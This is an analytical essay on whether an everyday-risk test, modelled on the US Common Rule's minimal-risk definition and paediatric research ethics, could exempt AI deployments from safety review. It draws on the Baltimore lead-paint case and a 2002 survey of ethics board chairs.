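# Using an Everyday-Risk Test to Exempt AI Deployments from Safety Review

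## What a minimal-risk exemption is and what it has to specify

A minimal-risk exemption lets an activity skip some or all of a safety review because its risk is small. Under an everyday-risk test, "small" means no greater than the risks people face in ordinary life. Suppose a company gives an existing AI chatbot a warmer tone. The test would have to settle whether the company can release the change immediately or must first put it through full safety review, meaning the most thorough assessment the rules require before deployment.

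The best-known everyday-risk test is part of the Common Rule, the US regulation on research with human subjects. Federal agencies published the rule in 1991 and revised it heavily in 2017, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Research Subjects (Common Rule)* (2026). It covers research that those agencies support, so it would not normally apply to a company updating its own product. It is still a useful model for AI because researchers and reviewers have had decades to find its weak points.

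### The US definition

Section 102(j) of the *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018), from the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), defines risk as minimal when "the probability and magnitude of harm or discomfort anticipated in the research" are no greater "in and of themselves" than those "ordinarily encountered in daily life" or those of "routine physical or psychological examinations or tests". The official Code of Federal Regulations (2020) has the same wording.

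That sentence contains two standards, routine examinations and daily life. Routine examinations are fairly well defined, so a committee can find out what a doctor does at a check-up, or what a standard questionnaire contains, and compare the study's procedures with it. There is no such list for daily life, which includes commuting, contact sports, quarrels and identity theft, so the committee has to decide which of these are ordinary and how likely each one is. In a 2008 text, the US National Science Foundation (NSF) read the definition as a set of alternative standards, which suggests that a study can qualify by meeting any one of them.

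The comparison with routine examinations is of little use for a chatbot, because no routine test resembles months of conversation with a machine. An AI version of the rule would depend almost entirely on the comparison with daily life, which is the vaguer of the two.

### What a minimal-risk finding allows

In US research, a finding of minimal risk mainly makes a faster kind of review available. It also permits the ethics board, called an institutional review board (IRB), to waive consent, but it does not by itself exempt a study from review.

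Full review takes place at a meeting of the board, which has at least five members. A majority of the members must attend, including at least one whose main concerns are not scientific, and most of those present must approve the study. Under expedited review, the chairperson or one experienced member can approve the study alone, though only the full board can reject it. Unless the board decides otherwise, expedited studies also don't need the yearly re-examination that other studies do.

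HHS (1998) published a list of procedures that governs access to the faster route. It includes drawing up to 550 millilitres of blood from a healthy adult over eight weeks, magnetic resonance imaging without sedation, and interviews. Before the rule was revised, a study had to use only listed procedures and also pose no more than minimal risk, and being on the list was not evidence of minimal risk. Under the revised rule, a reviewer may use the faster route for listed research unless they find more than minimal risk, and the board's records must include the reasons for any such finding. *Recommendations on the Expedited Review List*, by the HHS advisory committee SACHRP, describes this as a presumption that listed studies are minimal risk. A reviewer who accepts the presumption does not have to explain why.

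To waive consent, the board must also find that the research could not practicably go ahead without the waiver and that the waiver will not harm people's rights and welfare. McRae, Weijer and colleagues (2011), in *When is informed consent required in cluster randomized trials in health research?*, illustrated the practical problem with a malaria trial in rural Pakistan, where researchers divided 180 square kilometres into nine sectors and sprayed the living quarters in some of them with a new insecticide. When an intervention covers a whole district, asking each resident for consent may be unworkable, and refusing may make little difference because the resident can hardly avoid the intervention. An update that reaches every user of a chatbot on the same day raises a similar problem. When consent is waived in such cases, people depend more on the minimal-risk finding for protection, so a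 mistaken finding does more harm.

Outright exemption depends on a list of eight categories in the revised rule, none of which uses the minimal-risk definition. They include normal teaching practice, surveys that meet certain privacy conditions, taste tests of wholesome food, and "benign behavioral interventions" such as having adults play an online game. The rule's drafters judged the risk once, when they wrote the list, so whoever applies it only has to recognise the category. A journal article, *Exemptions and Institutional Review Board Review* (2020), summarised the exempt tier as low-risk research in which even later changes don't need board approval. So "minimal-risk exemption" is a loose name for the American arrangement, where minimal risk mostly qualifies research for a lighter review.

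The chatbot update most resembles "minor changes in previously approved research", which another part of the rule also makes eligible for expedited review. The rule does not define "minor". Researchers must keep to the original plan until a reviewer approves the change, except where they need to remove an apparent immediate hazard. Under an equivalent rule, a company could withdraw a faulty update at once but could not release a new one until a reviewer had approved it.

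### Lower lines and upper lines

A risk threshold can exempt activities below it from review, as the US exempt list is meant to do, or qualify them for a lighter review, as the expedited procedure does. A threshold can also set the maximum permitted risk, above which nobody may proceed. An exemption threshold is lower than this maximum.

British nuclear regulation sets both an upper and a lower threshold for the risk that a member of the public dies. According to *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024), a risk above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year is "unacceptable", and one below 1 in a million is "broadly acceptable". A plant in the hundredfold range between them is neither ruled out nor accepted without further scrutiny.

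Most threshold proposals for AI concern the upper limit of acceptable risk. Koessler and her co-authors define risk thresholds as limits on how much estimated risk is acceptable, and discuss them as an aid in deciding whether to train or release a powerful model. At the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be "intolerable" without adequate mitigation. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) responds to that promise. It uses "minimal" for small increases in risk over an appropriate base case, but it aims to find the point at which developers must stop.

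Koessler and colleagues come closest to a lower threshold when they discuss compute thresholds, which are based on the amount of computation used to train a model. They would use these only as a first filter, to pick out models that deserve a closer look. They acknowledge that computation is a poor proxy for risk, but a developer can measure it early and cheaply.

It is more important for a minimal-risk exemption to be easy to apply than for a cap on high risk. A regulator can apply a cap after a full assessment has produced an estimate of the risk. An exemption is meant to avoid that assessment, so the regulator has to decide on it beforehand, using only what can be known about a system without studying it closely. This is a good reason to prefer lists of categories and to doubt any test that requires an accurate risk estimate in order to decide whether to make one.

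Descriptions of the European Union's AI Act also use the phrase "minimal risk", but with a different meaning. The European Commission's *AI Act* page sorts AI systems into four levels: unacceptable, high, limited, and "minimal or no risk". The last level covers systems that fall into none of the others, and it involves no comparison with daily life. A separate provision of the Act contains the legal test for exempting a system that appears on its high-risk list.

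### Why exempt anything

Review takes skilled people's time, and a board that spends hours on a harmless survey has less time for a dangerous trial. Review also causes delays. At Ohio State University, it typically takes about three weeks just to learn that a study is exempt. At that pace, a software company that released a change every week would always have about three changes waiting, and some of them might be safety fixes. If a review costs about the same for every firm, it is a far greater burden for a firm of ten people than for a firm of ten thousand.

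American officials find the burden argument persuasive. HHS's *Statement of Regulatory Priorities for Fiscal Year 2026* lists a possible revision of the Common Rule that would widen exemptions for some low-risk research and allow more flexible review of "de minimis protocol changes", meaning trivial changes to a study plan. In *Trump Plans to Redefine Informed Consent for Human Research Subjects*, Gill (2026) reported in September that officials were still drafting the proposal. Gill objected that it would make things easier for researchers at the expense of vulnerable subjects.

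A simple rule shows what is at stake on each side. Let H be the expected harm if the system goes out without review, r the share of that harm which review would remove, and C the cost of the review, delay included. Then exempt the system when

H × r < C.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose a chatbot has 2 million users and a change gives each of them a 1 in 100,000 chance of a harm valued at $2,000. On average, 20 people would suffer the harm, so H is $40,000. A review that removed 30 per cent of the harm would save $12,000, so it would not be worth holding if it cost $50,000. The table shows variations on this example.

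| Invented case | Expected harm (H) | Harm that review removes (H × r) | Cost of review (C) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 million users | $40,000 | $12,000 | $50,000 | exempt |
| 200 million users, same risk to each | $4,000,000 | $1,200,000 | $50,000 | review |
| 2 million users, with a 1 in 1,000 chance that the true harm is $400 million | about $440,000 | about $132,000 | $50,000 | review |

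No individual is worse off in the second case than in the first, so a test based only on individual risk would treat the two alike. With these figures, the answer changes at a little over 8 million users. But if most of the burden of review comes from users waiting for an improvement, that burden also grows with the number of users, and the size of the deployment matters much less. Only the fixed part, such as the reviewers' hours, stays the same.

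In the third case, the developer's best guess is still $40,000, but a small chance that the guess is badly wrong is enough to justify the review. Much of a review's value may come from catching such mistakes, which are hard for a developer to see when filling in an exemption form.

The rule would also exempt a system with an expected harm of $10 million if the available review could remove only a thousandth of that harm, saving $10,000. Skipping a useless review may be sensible, but releasing the system may still be unwise, and that is a matter for the upper line. The calculation also treats the company's savings and other people's harm as interchangeable, and research has consent requirements partly because they are not.

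### The four choices

An everyday-risk test is a shortcut that replaces an estimate of harm with a quick comparison to the risks of ordinary life, which the cost rule does not mention. It leaves out how many people are exposed and how much good a review would do. To be usable, the test has to specify four things.

A minimal-risk exemption has to specify a comparator, the activity or product whose risk is compared with the deployment's. For a chatbot, the comparator might be a conversation with a friend, a web search, a competitor's chatbot or last week's version of the same chatbot. Nearly every change looks small when compared with last week's version.

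A test must also specify the reference population, the people whose everyday risks count. The US definition refers to daily life but doesn't specify whose, an omission that has been disputed longest in research on children. Institutions have had to decide for themselves. The University of Washington's *minimal risk* page, for instance, adds a local policy of applying an absolute standard, which is the same for everyone.

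An exemption also has to specify the unit of risk. Koessler and colleagues note that aviation regulators count risk per flight-hour and nuclear regulators per plant-year. A chatbot's risk could be stated per use, per person or in total. To use another invented figure, a chatbot with a 1 in 10 million chance of serious harm in each conversation would pose a yearly risk of about 1 in 10,000 to someone who has 1,000 conversations a year, and the expected toll across 200 million such users would be 20,000 people a year. The US definition considers the risk to an individual subject, regardless of how many subjects there are. Under the rule, boards should also leave aside the possible long-range effects of applying what a study discovers, such as effects on public policy. A chatbot regulator who copied that approach would miss aggregate risk (the harm summed over everyone exposed) and much of the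 effect on people who never use the product.

Finally, an exemption has to specify who decides whether the test is met. US regulations do not specify who at an institution may declare a study exempt. The HHS office that oversees them, the Office for Human Research Protections, advises against leaving the decision to investigators, because they have a conflict of interest. Yet it accepts that an institution might let researchers complete a yes-or-no checklist, file it and start work immediately, provided the answers lead to correct decisions. The University of Oregon's *Exempt Review Changes* describes a middle course in which investigators assess their own study and a university office then verifies the result. The AI equivalent of the checklist is self-classification, in which developers decide whether their own systems are exempt. Koessler and colleagues warn that risk thresholds can encourage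 artificially low risk estimates, and a developer in a hurry has that incentive at every release. HHS keeps the final say over the studies it supports, and its oversight office recommends that institutions record which exemption they relied on so that auditors can check. A rule that let AI developers classify their own systems would need similar records and an authority with the same power to overrule the developers.

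## Research on children: whose everyday risks count

Unlike adults, young children cannot weigh a study's risks and refuse to take part, so someone else has to decide how much risk they may bear for other people's benefit. When research offers a child no medical benefit, the US rules set that limit with the same definition of minimal risk, based on the risks of daily life, that gives adult studies a faster review. A mistake about whose daily life the definition refers to can expose children to risks they never agreed to.

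### Minimal risk as a cap

HHS adopted extra rules for research on children in 1983, according to the National Research Council and Institute of Medicine's *Ethical Considerations for Research on Housing-Related Health Hazards Involving Children* (2005). Under these rules, a local ethics board can approve a study that offers the child no direct benefit if its risk is no more than minimal. For children with a disorder or condition, the board can also accept a "minor increase" over minimal risk if the study is likely to yield vital knowledge about that condition. Researchers who want to go further, or to expose healthy children to more than minimal risk, need approval from the Secretary of HHS, who decides after a panel of experts gives its advice.

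Researchers seldom take that route. Levine, Genel and colleagues (2011), in *Overcoming burdens in the regulation of clinical research in children*, counted 22 referrals between 1991 and 2010. The government approved six and rejected four, and the other 12 never received a decision. Under the process in use since 2005, the median wait was about ten months for conditional approval and almost eight more for final approval.

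The cap does not apply to a treatment that might help the child directly. The board instead weighs the risk against the expected benefit. Researchers therefore gain considerable freedom if they can describe a procedure as beneficial.

Some people would set the cap at zero. The bioethicist Paul Ramsey argued that research without benefit to the subject requires the subject's own consent. He thought parents could not give that consent for a child because they must act in their own child's interest. Richard McCormick, another bioethicist, answered that everyone, including children, ought to help others when the risk is small, and that a parent may consent to what the child ought to choose. The National Commission for the Protection of Human Subjects, which Congress had created to develop research guidelines, discussed the debate in *Research Involving Children* (1977). The commissioners doubted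 McCormick's inference because adults often decline to do what they ought to do and have a right to decline. They also thought Ramsey's ban was too restrictive. In *Three Steps to Protecting Pediatric Research Participants from Excessive Risks*, Wendler (2006) explains that a ban could prevent, for example, the early studies that show which doses of a new medicine to use in later trials on children.

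McCormick's argument works only while the risk is small, so it needs a definition of "small".

### Healthy children, or the children in the study

The Commission defined minimal risk in terms of the harm that healthy children normally encounter in daily life or routine examinations. Its examples included routine immunisation, modest changes in diet, blood and urine samples, and most questionnaires. The 1981 federal definition did not mention healthy children or any other group. *Ethical Conduct of Clinical Research Involving Children* (Institute of Medicine, 2004) found that the preamble to the 1981 rule referred instead to the daily life of "the subjects of the research". That phrase was not in the rule itself, so boards had to choose whether to compare a study's risks with those in the lives of healthy children or with those in the lives of the children being studied.

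These readings correspond to an absolute standard and a relative standard. Let r be the risk that a study poses to the children who would take part in it. Then a study counts as minimal risk when

- r ≤ the daily risk of healthy children in safe surroundings (absolute standard), or
- r ≤ the daily risk of the children in the study (relative standard).

The two standards differ only in the limit they set on risk. Under either one, the board has to estimate the risk r for the actual participants. An injection into a muscle is safe for most children but dangerous for a child with haemophilia, and a procedure that hardly affects an eight-year-old may be risky for a baby. An absolute standard stops a child's misfortunes from raising the limit, but the board still has to account for some children being more easily harmed than others.

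Levine and colleagues describe a diabetes trial in which one ethics board objected to a screening test that has children drink glucose. The investigator pointed out that a child weighing 35 kilograms would drink 61 grams of it, less than the 64 grams in a medium orange drink from McDonald's. The board eventually approved the study. The orange drink is a good comparator because it is specific and children do drink it. But the children in this trial had antibodies indicating a high risk of type 1 diabetes, so the comparison was reassuring only if that much sugar was safe for them too.

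Several arguments favour a relative standard. A familiar procedure may frighten a child less, and the rule on minor increases draws on this idea by requiring experiences comparable with those in the children's own medical or social lives. Levine and colleagues also want boards to consider the risks adolescents ordinarily run and the independence adults allow them. And a limit based on comfortable lives elsewhere might keep useful research out of the places whose children need it most.

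A relative limit rises with hardship, so the most sheltered children would get the most protection. Wendler notes that the daily-life standard would seem to let researchers expose children in war-torn areas to enormous risks for the benefit of others. The South African Medical Research Council avoids this result by referring to the daily lives of people "in a stable society". The Institute of Medicine's committee rejected the relative standard because it would allow more risk for children who already bear the burdens of illness or poverty. The committee considered this unjust and a stretch of the ordinary meaning of "minimal". It also warned of social conflict if disadvantaged communities learned that researchers could expose their children to more risk than better-off children.

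Existing hardship can also make an additional risk more harmful. In Wendler's example, a sick child already gives blood often as part of treatment. Frequent sampling can make additional samples more likely to cause anaemia, so their risk may be higher for this child than for a healthy one. A board might still consider a few more samples routine for this child, and a relative standard would then raise the risk limit for a child who needs more caution.

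An absolute standard also has a problem, because even healthy children face risks that nobody thinks they should. The Institute of Medicine's committee cites a board that classed a study of healthy six- to ten-year-olds as minimal risk, although it involved a night in hospital, several hours of infusions and two intravenous lines. The board's minutes referred to what a child might encounter "while playing in traffic". The study was later reclassified as a minor increase over minimal risk. The committee was also wary of using whatever the law and public opinion allow as the comparison, noting that researchers in a state that permitted spanking in schools could claim that hitting a child was minimal risk. *Rethinking Risk in Pediatric Research* reports a wider pattern of classing increasingly risky interventions as minimal risk.

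Expert committees have nevertheless settled on the absolute standard. The Institute of Medicine's committee recommended judging risk against the normal experiences of "average, healthy, normal children", taking into account age and how long any harm might last. In 2005 SACHRP, the advisory committee to HHS, endorsed a similar standard and specified that the children should be living in safe environments.

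Neither recommendation changed the rule, and the revised text still does not specify whose everyday risks count. Levine and colleagues, reporting on a 2008 conference of researchers, ethicists and officials, thought that rewriting the definition might do more harm than good, because they feared political interference and an overly rigid result. They preferred that regulators adopt SACHRP's reading as guidance, but this had not happened by 2011. The absolute standard therefore has strong expert support but is not part of the definition.

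### The Baltimore lead-paint study

The choice of standard would have mattered a great deal in the study behind *Ericka Grimes v. Kennedy Krieger Institute, Inc*, which the Court of Appeals of Maryland decided in 2001. The institute, which is associated with Johns Hopkins University, studied whether cheap repairs could protect children from lead paint. Lead can damage a young child's growth and mental development. Removing the hazard completely sometimes cost more than the house was worth, and some landlords were abandoning their properties instead.

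The researchers planned five groups of 25 houses. Three groups contained lead and received partial repairs, with spending limits of $1,650, $3,500 and $6,000 to $7,000. The fourth had already undergone full treatment, and the fifth consisted of modern houses, presumably free of lead paint. The researchers recruited families with at least one child between five months and four years old. They would measure the lead in the house dust and the children's blood over two years.

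Ericka Grimes was a baby living in one of the houses when her mother joined the study in March 1993. Dust samples taken that month showed "hot spots" of lead, but the institute did not tell her mother about them until December. The concentration of lead in Ericka's blood rose from below 9 micrograms per decilitre in April, which counted as normal at the time, to 32 by September.

Her family and another sued for negligence. The trial court dismissed both cases because it found that the institute had no legal duty to the children. Maryland's highest court reversed, holding that researchers can owe such a duty, and sent the cases back without deciding whether the institute had been negligent. It also held that a parent cannot consent to a child's participation in research that offers no treatment and carries "any risk" of injury. After universities protested, the court explained that by "any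 risk" it meant identifiable risks greater than "the minimal kind of risk that is inherent in any endeavor". The National Research Council and Institute of Medicine found it unclear whether the court was trying to match the federal definition. The ruling therefore didn't settle whose daily life should count.

The facts still make a good test of the two standards. About 95 per cent of Baltimore's private low-income housing contained lead paint. Under a relative standard, the institute could have argued that lead dust was part of daily life for the children it recruited, and that living in a partly repaired house therefore posed minimal risk. Its lawyer came close to making this argument at the hearing, telling the judges that "there's a risk with everything we do". The argument fails under an absolute standard, because healthy toddlers in safe surroundings don't live with hazardous amounts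 of lead dust.

A better defense of the study is that the children might otherwise have lived in houses with no repairs at all. In Wendler's method for assessing research, this point is separate from the everyday-risk test. A board first determines the net risk by comparing what the study does with the alternatives open to the same children. It then compares any net risk with the risks average children face in daily life. A child who would have lived in a worse house faces no net risk from moving into a better one, so the second comparison is unnecessary.

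How far this helps the institute depends on facts the court did not have. Ericka's family already lived in their house. The other family rented theirs after the repairs, and the researchers had encouraged landlords to let to families with young children. Any family that could have found a lead-free home would have been worse off in the study. The repairs also do not excuse the nine months of silence about the hot spots, during which Ericka's mother could have cleaned or moved.

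The case also shows that researchers can game a cap on risk by reclassifying a procedure without making it safer. In 1992 the ethics board at Johns Hopkins questioned taking blood from the children in modern houses, who would gain nothing from the study. It suggested telling their families that the tests would show whether safe housing alone was enough to keep the children's lead levels acceptable, "thereby indicating" that the children were gaining some benefit. The court concluded that the board had encouraged the researchers to misrepresent the study so that it would face a lower safety standard. The relabelling may have been unnecessary, since the Commission had listed blood samples among its examples of minimal risk.

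### Why everyday risk should matter at all

Even a clear choice of reference population doesn't solve the more basic problem of justifying the comparison with everyday risks. People run many risks without thinking about them, but that doesn't obviously make it right to impose similar risks on a child for the sake of strangers. Binik (2017), in *A Defense of The-Risks-of-Daily-Life*, reviews the main attempts to justify the comparison and offers a new justification.

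Benjamin Freedman, Abraham Fuks and Charles Weijer proposed in 1993 that research risks replace everyday ones. While a child is giving blood in a clinic, they aren't exposed to the risks of playing on a climbing frame. If the clinic is no more dangerous than the playground, the child's total risk doesn't go up.

Suppose, using invented figures, that an ordinary hour carries a one in a million chance of injury, and a child spends two hours in a clinic where the total risk is two in a million. If the visit has no lasting effects, the study has added no risk, because the two hours in the clinic replace two ordinary hours that were equally risky. Now suppose the child also receives an experimental drug that carries a further three in a million risk over the following week. The child goes home and resumes cycling, so the drug's risk is added to the normal risks of cycling instead of replacing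 them.

Binik makes this objection, and it defeats the argument as a general defence. The original authors had claimed only that the risks were substitutive "to a degree", so a narrower version still holds for brief procedures without after-effects. Even that version allows a two-hour visit only as much risk as the two hours it displaces. A board that allowed the visit as much risk as a 14-hour waking day would accept a risk of 14 in a million, of which 12 in a million would be additional.

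Freedman and his co-authors also argued that everyday risks are socially acceptable as well as common. But as Binik observes, some children face persistent bullying or abuse every day, which nobody regards as acceptable. Restricting the comparison to children who live well removes most such cases, but it doesn't explain why the remaining risks are justified, since people may never have considered them.

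Loretta Kopelman and David Resnik would rely on routine examinations instead. Kopelman objected that the daily-life test decides which studies are safe enough for children by referring to the risks that people normally run, which are even less clear. But Binik points out that a check-up is meant to help the child who has it, so we can learn little from its risks about what a child may bear for others. Wendler also found that US guidelines for healthy children recommended only one invasive test, a heel prick at birth, so this standard would rule out nearly all research with any net risk. Kopelman and Resnik could fairly reply that Binik's objection applies equally to the standard she prefers, because much of daily life benefits the child too. In *Making Sense of the Undue Burden Interpretation of Minimal Risk*, Resnik has since described the concept of minimal risk, as applied to children,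 as "fraught with controversy".

Wendler has proposed a comparison that avoids this difficulty. According to Binik, he would permit the risks that society accepts when children do charitable activities, such as planting crops or collecting donations. These activities resemble research more closely than a check-up does, because they are meant to help strangers and may not succeed. Binik thinks the comparison is too narrow, since children also take part in worthwhile activities other than charity, such as events that promote religious harmony. Her more serious objection is that babies don't do charitable work, so the standard seems to exclude them from research that other babies need.

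Charities vary the risk they allow according to what a child can understand and do. Habitat for Humanity, which builds homes for poor families, lets children raise funds from age five, clear debris from ten and help with construction from 16. Extending that pattern to babies would make the acceptable risk for them close to zero, even if, as a defender of Wendler's standard could answer, only the level of risk has to match and a baby need not be capable of generosity. The charity comparison works much better for a teenager who has agreed to take part.

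Binik's own standard is based on the daily lives of children who are "not unduly burdened", meaning children who fare well, with high levels of goods such as health, close relationships, play, bodily integrity and happiness. This excludes children in the war zone and the lead-contaminated house, as well as a physically healthy child with a violent parent, whom a standard based on health alone might include. But this reference population is easier to dispute, because a board can find out whether children are healthy more easily than it can decide whether they are flourishing.

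Binik argues that these children's risks are acceptable because they are part of a reasonable trade-off between safety and a meaningful life. Wendler had objected that people are comfortable with everyday risks partly because they misjudge them. For example, people underestimate common causes of death and assume that accidents happen to others. Binik replies that better statistics would not stop most families from driving to the grocery store. They decide mainly by whether the trip is worth making, which she thinks is sensible.

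Wendler also objects that children usually get something in return for everyday risks. A playground offers exercise and friends, while a research procedure may offer the child nothing. Binik responds with examples of everyday risks that don't benefit the child, such as riding along on a parent's work errand. She adds that communities accept some risks for shared goals, as when children help with recycling and occasionally cut themselves.

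These examples support a lower cap than the phrase "risks of daily life" suggests. The child who helps with recycling does it for other people's benefit, but the likely harm is a cut finger. Car journeys can cause serious injury, and most of them benefit the child or the family. Binik herself suggests limiting the comparison to everyday experiences that are acceptable even without direct benefit to the child, which would exclude much of the danger in an ordinary day.

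The trade-off defence also depends on what the risk is for. A parent who accepts the danger of a drive to a peace rally has not agreed to an equal danger for a trivial purpose. In research, a separate rule partly addresses this by requiring the board to find the risks reasonable in relation to the expected benefits and knowledge. An exemption for commercial AI products would have no such check unless someone added one. Under Binik's reasoning, a developer would have to show not only that a product is no more dangerous than a car journey but also that it is worth the risk, which a quick comparison of probabilities cannot establish.

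### AI users in a mental-health crisis

The arguments above are about research on children, so applying them to AI is an inference, not a position taken by anyone cited here. Adults in a mental-health crisis also differ from young children. Many can still make their own decisions, and they choose to use a chatbot. But they usually have no say in whether a company changes it, and a crisis may make it harder for them to notice that the change is harming them.

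Suppose again that a company gives its chatbot a warmer tone. The standards would set very different limits on the risk to users in crisis.

| Standard | What sets the limit | Likely result for users in crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Relative | Each user's own daily risk | The worse the crisis, the more risk the company may add without review |
| Absolute | The daily risk of healthy people in safe surroundings | Review, unless the added risk is small even by a healthy person's standards |
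| Routine examinations | The risk of something like a mental-health questionnaire | Almost no change is exempt |
| Charitable activities | The risk that society would let such a person take as a volunteer | Very little risk is allowed, perhaps none in an acute crisis |
| Not unduly burdened | The daily risk of people who are faring well | Similar to the absolute standard, but the change must also be worthwhile |

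Suppose, using invented figures, that a healthy person in safe surroundings has a 1 in 100,000 chance of serious self-harm in a given month, and a person in crisis has a 1 in 100 chance. The new tone adds 1 in 1,000 to the monthly risk for users in crisis and nothing for anyone else. Under a relative standard, the change is exempt because the added risk is only a tenth of what these users already face. If 50,000 users are in crisis, about 50 more of them would seriously harm themselves each month. Under an absolute standard, the added risk is 100 times the limit of 1 in 100,000, so the company would have to submit the change for full safety review.

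The absolute standard works here only if the company estimates the risk to users in crisis separately. If the chatbot has 10 million users, 50 additional cases average out to a risk of 1 in 200,000 per user, which is below the limit. The company could then declare the change exempt even under this stricter standard. Wendler's advice to ethics boards would prevent this. When a risk varies a lot between groups, he wants the board to assess each group separately and consider excluding those in most danger. A company with a public chatbot may not know which users are in crisis, so it often could not exclude them and would have to estimate their risk before release or give up the exemption.

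Risk replacement does little to support the company's case. A conversation can influence someone long after it ends, just as a drug can keep acting after a child leaves the clinic. The time spent with the chatbot may also have replaced a call to a friend that would have made the user safer.

A more promising defence is that the warmer tone might comfort people in crisis and reduce their overall risk. If it did, there would be no net risk to compare with daily life, and a rule that delayed the change would leave those users worse off. But the company would need evidence of the benefit, and someone independent would have to check it. The ethics board in Baltimore showed how easily an institution can find a benefit when claiming one makes approval easier, so a claim like this calls for a review, perhaps a quick one, rather than an exemption.

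## The 2002 survey of ethics board chairs: how consistently the test is applied

Reviewers who agree on whose daily life counts can still disagree about how dangerous that life is, or about whether a procedure is more dangerous. If they disagree often, whether a study gets full review depends on who assesses it. The best-known evidence comes from *How Do Institutional Review Boards Apply the Federal Risk and Benefit Standards* (2004), in which Shah, Whittle and colleagues reported telephone interviews with US ethics board chairs between May and August 2002.

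### What the chairs answered

The researchers began with 262 boards. They took 154 from associations of children's hospitals and paediatric departments and 37 from an industry association's list, and picked 71 at random from a federal register. After they removed boards that had closed, boards that reviewed little or no research on children, and chairs with less than a year's experience, 224 remained. Of these, 188 chairs took part, a response rate of 84 per cent. Four-fifths of these chairs had served on a board for at least six years, and 91 per cent called themselves very or moderately familiar with the federal rules on research with children.

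The chairs rated procedures that researchers might perform on 11-year-olds purely for research. The children were healthy in every case but one.

| Procedure | Minimal risk | Minor increase over minimal risk | More than a minor increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| One blood draw (10 ml) | 81% | 17% | 1% |
| Magnetic resonance imaging (MRI), no sedation | 48% | 35% | 9% |
| Confidential survey of sexual activity | 44% | 29% | 19% |
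| Allergy skin test | 23% | 43% | 27% |
| Weekly blood draws for six months | 15% | 51% | 32% |
| Electromyography (an electrical test of the muscles) | 9% | 44% | 41% |
| Drug study with a 1 in 100,000 risk of death | 7% | 30% | 59% |
| First test in children of a drug found safe in 500 adults | 5% | 23% | 65% |
| Lumbar puncture with sedation | 3% | 12% | 82% |
| Lumbar puncture without sedation | 2% | 16% | 78% |
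| The same, in ill children who had already had many | 6% | 32% | 56% |

The rows don't add up to 100 per cent because chairs could answer "don't know".

A single blood draw was the only procedure that most chairs called minimal risk. They split almost evenly on MRI and on the sexual-activity survey. Two randomly chosen chairs who gave a rating would disagree about half the time on whether either of these was minimal risk, as often as if they had tossed coins. On the allergy test, 23 per cent saw minimal risk, while 27 per cent thought it too risky to approve unless the child might benefit.

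Shah and colleagues treat procedures with the middle rating as ones a board can approve. But that rating applies only to research on children with a disorder or condition, so a chair who gave MRI the middle rating could not properly have approved a scan of a healthy child who had nothing to gain from it. The line between the first two ratings therefore matters most.

Some answers seem to conflict with the definition. It accepts routine medical tests as a comparator, and an allergy skin test is one, yet 70 per cent of chairs rated it above minimal risk. Shah and colleagues suggest that chairs may have been unsure how anxious the test makes children. Chairs were also more lenient about lumbar punctures for ill children who had already had many, which suggests that some were applying a relative standard.

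Chairs aged 60 or over gave several procedures lower ratings than chairs under 50, while years of board experience and profession made no significant difference. Chairs who relied heavily on the federal definition tended to give higher ratings than those who used it little, even for a single blood draw. These estimates are very imprecise. For the blood draw, the odds that an older chair gave a lower rating were between 1.3 and 27 times the odds for a younger one.

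The interviewers also asked what counts as a direct benefit to the child, since a direct benefit removes the cap on risk. Sixty per cent of chairs counted counselling unrelated to the research, and 51 per cent counted extra medical care. Ten per cent counted payment, against federal guidance. A researcher might therefore have got some boards to approve a risky study by adding a few counselling sessions.

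The survey has limits. It recorded the views of chairs, who could not consult their colleagues, and the full board might have corrected an unusual opinion or been persuaded by it. The interviewers did not define minimal risk before asking for the ratings, because they expected experienced chairs to know the definition. When they later asked how much chairs relied on it, they read out only the part about daily life. The descriptions were also short, so two chairs who disagreed about an "allergy skin test" may have pictured different tests.

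### How dangerous is a car trip?

Shah and colleagues were especially critical of the ratings for the drug study. They wrote that a car trip across town in rush hour gives a child about a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying. If that figure is right, the drug was no more dangerous than an ordinary errand, and the 59 per cent of chairs who gave it the highest risk rating badly misjudged it.

But the figure for the car trip is hard to believe. A child who rode to and from school in such traffic for 180 days would make 360 trips and have about a 1 in 280 chance of dying that year. In a school with 1,000 such pupils, three or four would die each year. The figure looks more like a yearly risk than the risk of one trip.

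Wendler, Belsky and colleagues published much lower estimates in *Quantifying the Federal Minimal Risk Standard* (2005). They put the risk of death at about 0.06 per million for an average car trip by a child aged 14 or under, and at about 4 per million for a riskier trip by someone aged 15 to 19. Both estimates are below 1 in 100,000, which is 10 per million.

| Comparator | Deaths per million trips | Risk of the drug study as a multiple |
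|---|---|---|
| Average trip, age 14 or under (2005 estimate) | 0.06 | about 170 |
| Riskier trip, ages 15 to 19 (2005 estimate) | 4 | 2.5 |
| Rush-hour trip (Shah and colleagues) | 10 | 1 |

The chairs were rating a study of 11-year-olds, and the first row is the closest match for that age. At 170 times the risk of an average trip, the study looks like much more than a minor increase, so the cautious majority were probably right and the 7 per cent who called it minimal risk were probably wrong. A chair who was thinking of the older teenager's riskier trip could reasonably have called it a minor increase. All three comparators are car trips, which most people would accept as part of daily life, and a chair could justify any of the three ratings by choosing among them.

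The period of comparison also matters. If a child makes three average trips a day, the risk of death from those trips over a year is about 66 per million, and the drug study adds only 15 per cent to it. The US definition does not specify whether to compare a dose of a drug with one trip, one day or one year. A developer who could choose both the trip and the period could make the same AI product look either dangerous or trivial.

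Risks of death are easy to compare with each other, but harder to compare with risks of injury. Wendler and his co-authors also estimated that basketball causes about 1,900 injuries per million games. Deciding whether a drug with a 1 in 100,000 risk of death is safer than a basketball game requires judging how many ordinary sports injuries are as bad as one death.

### A method for comparing risks

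Rid, Emanuel and Wendler, in *Evaluating the Risks of Clinical Research* (2010), proposed a way to avoid that question. Their method, the Systematic Evaluation of Research Risks, compares harms only with other harms of similar severity. It has four steps:

1. List the harms that the procedure could cause.
2. Place each harm on a scale of severity with seven levels.
3. Estimate how likely each harm is, from published data where possible and otherwise from expert opinion.
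4. Compare each likelihood with the chance of an equally severe harm from the comparator. If every likelihood is comparable or lower, the procedure is no riskier than the comparator.

The scale began with five levels and grew to seven after focus groups and discussions with 43 experts. A harm's level depends on factors such as how much it hurts, how long it lasts, what treatment it needs, and how much it disrupts daily activities and plans. For example, a month of moderate insomnia is on the same level as a simple fracture, and a psychotic episode is on the same level as losing a finger.

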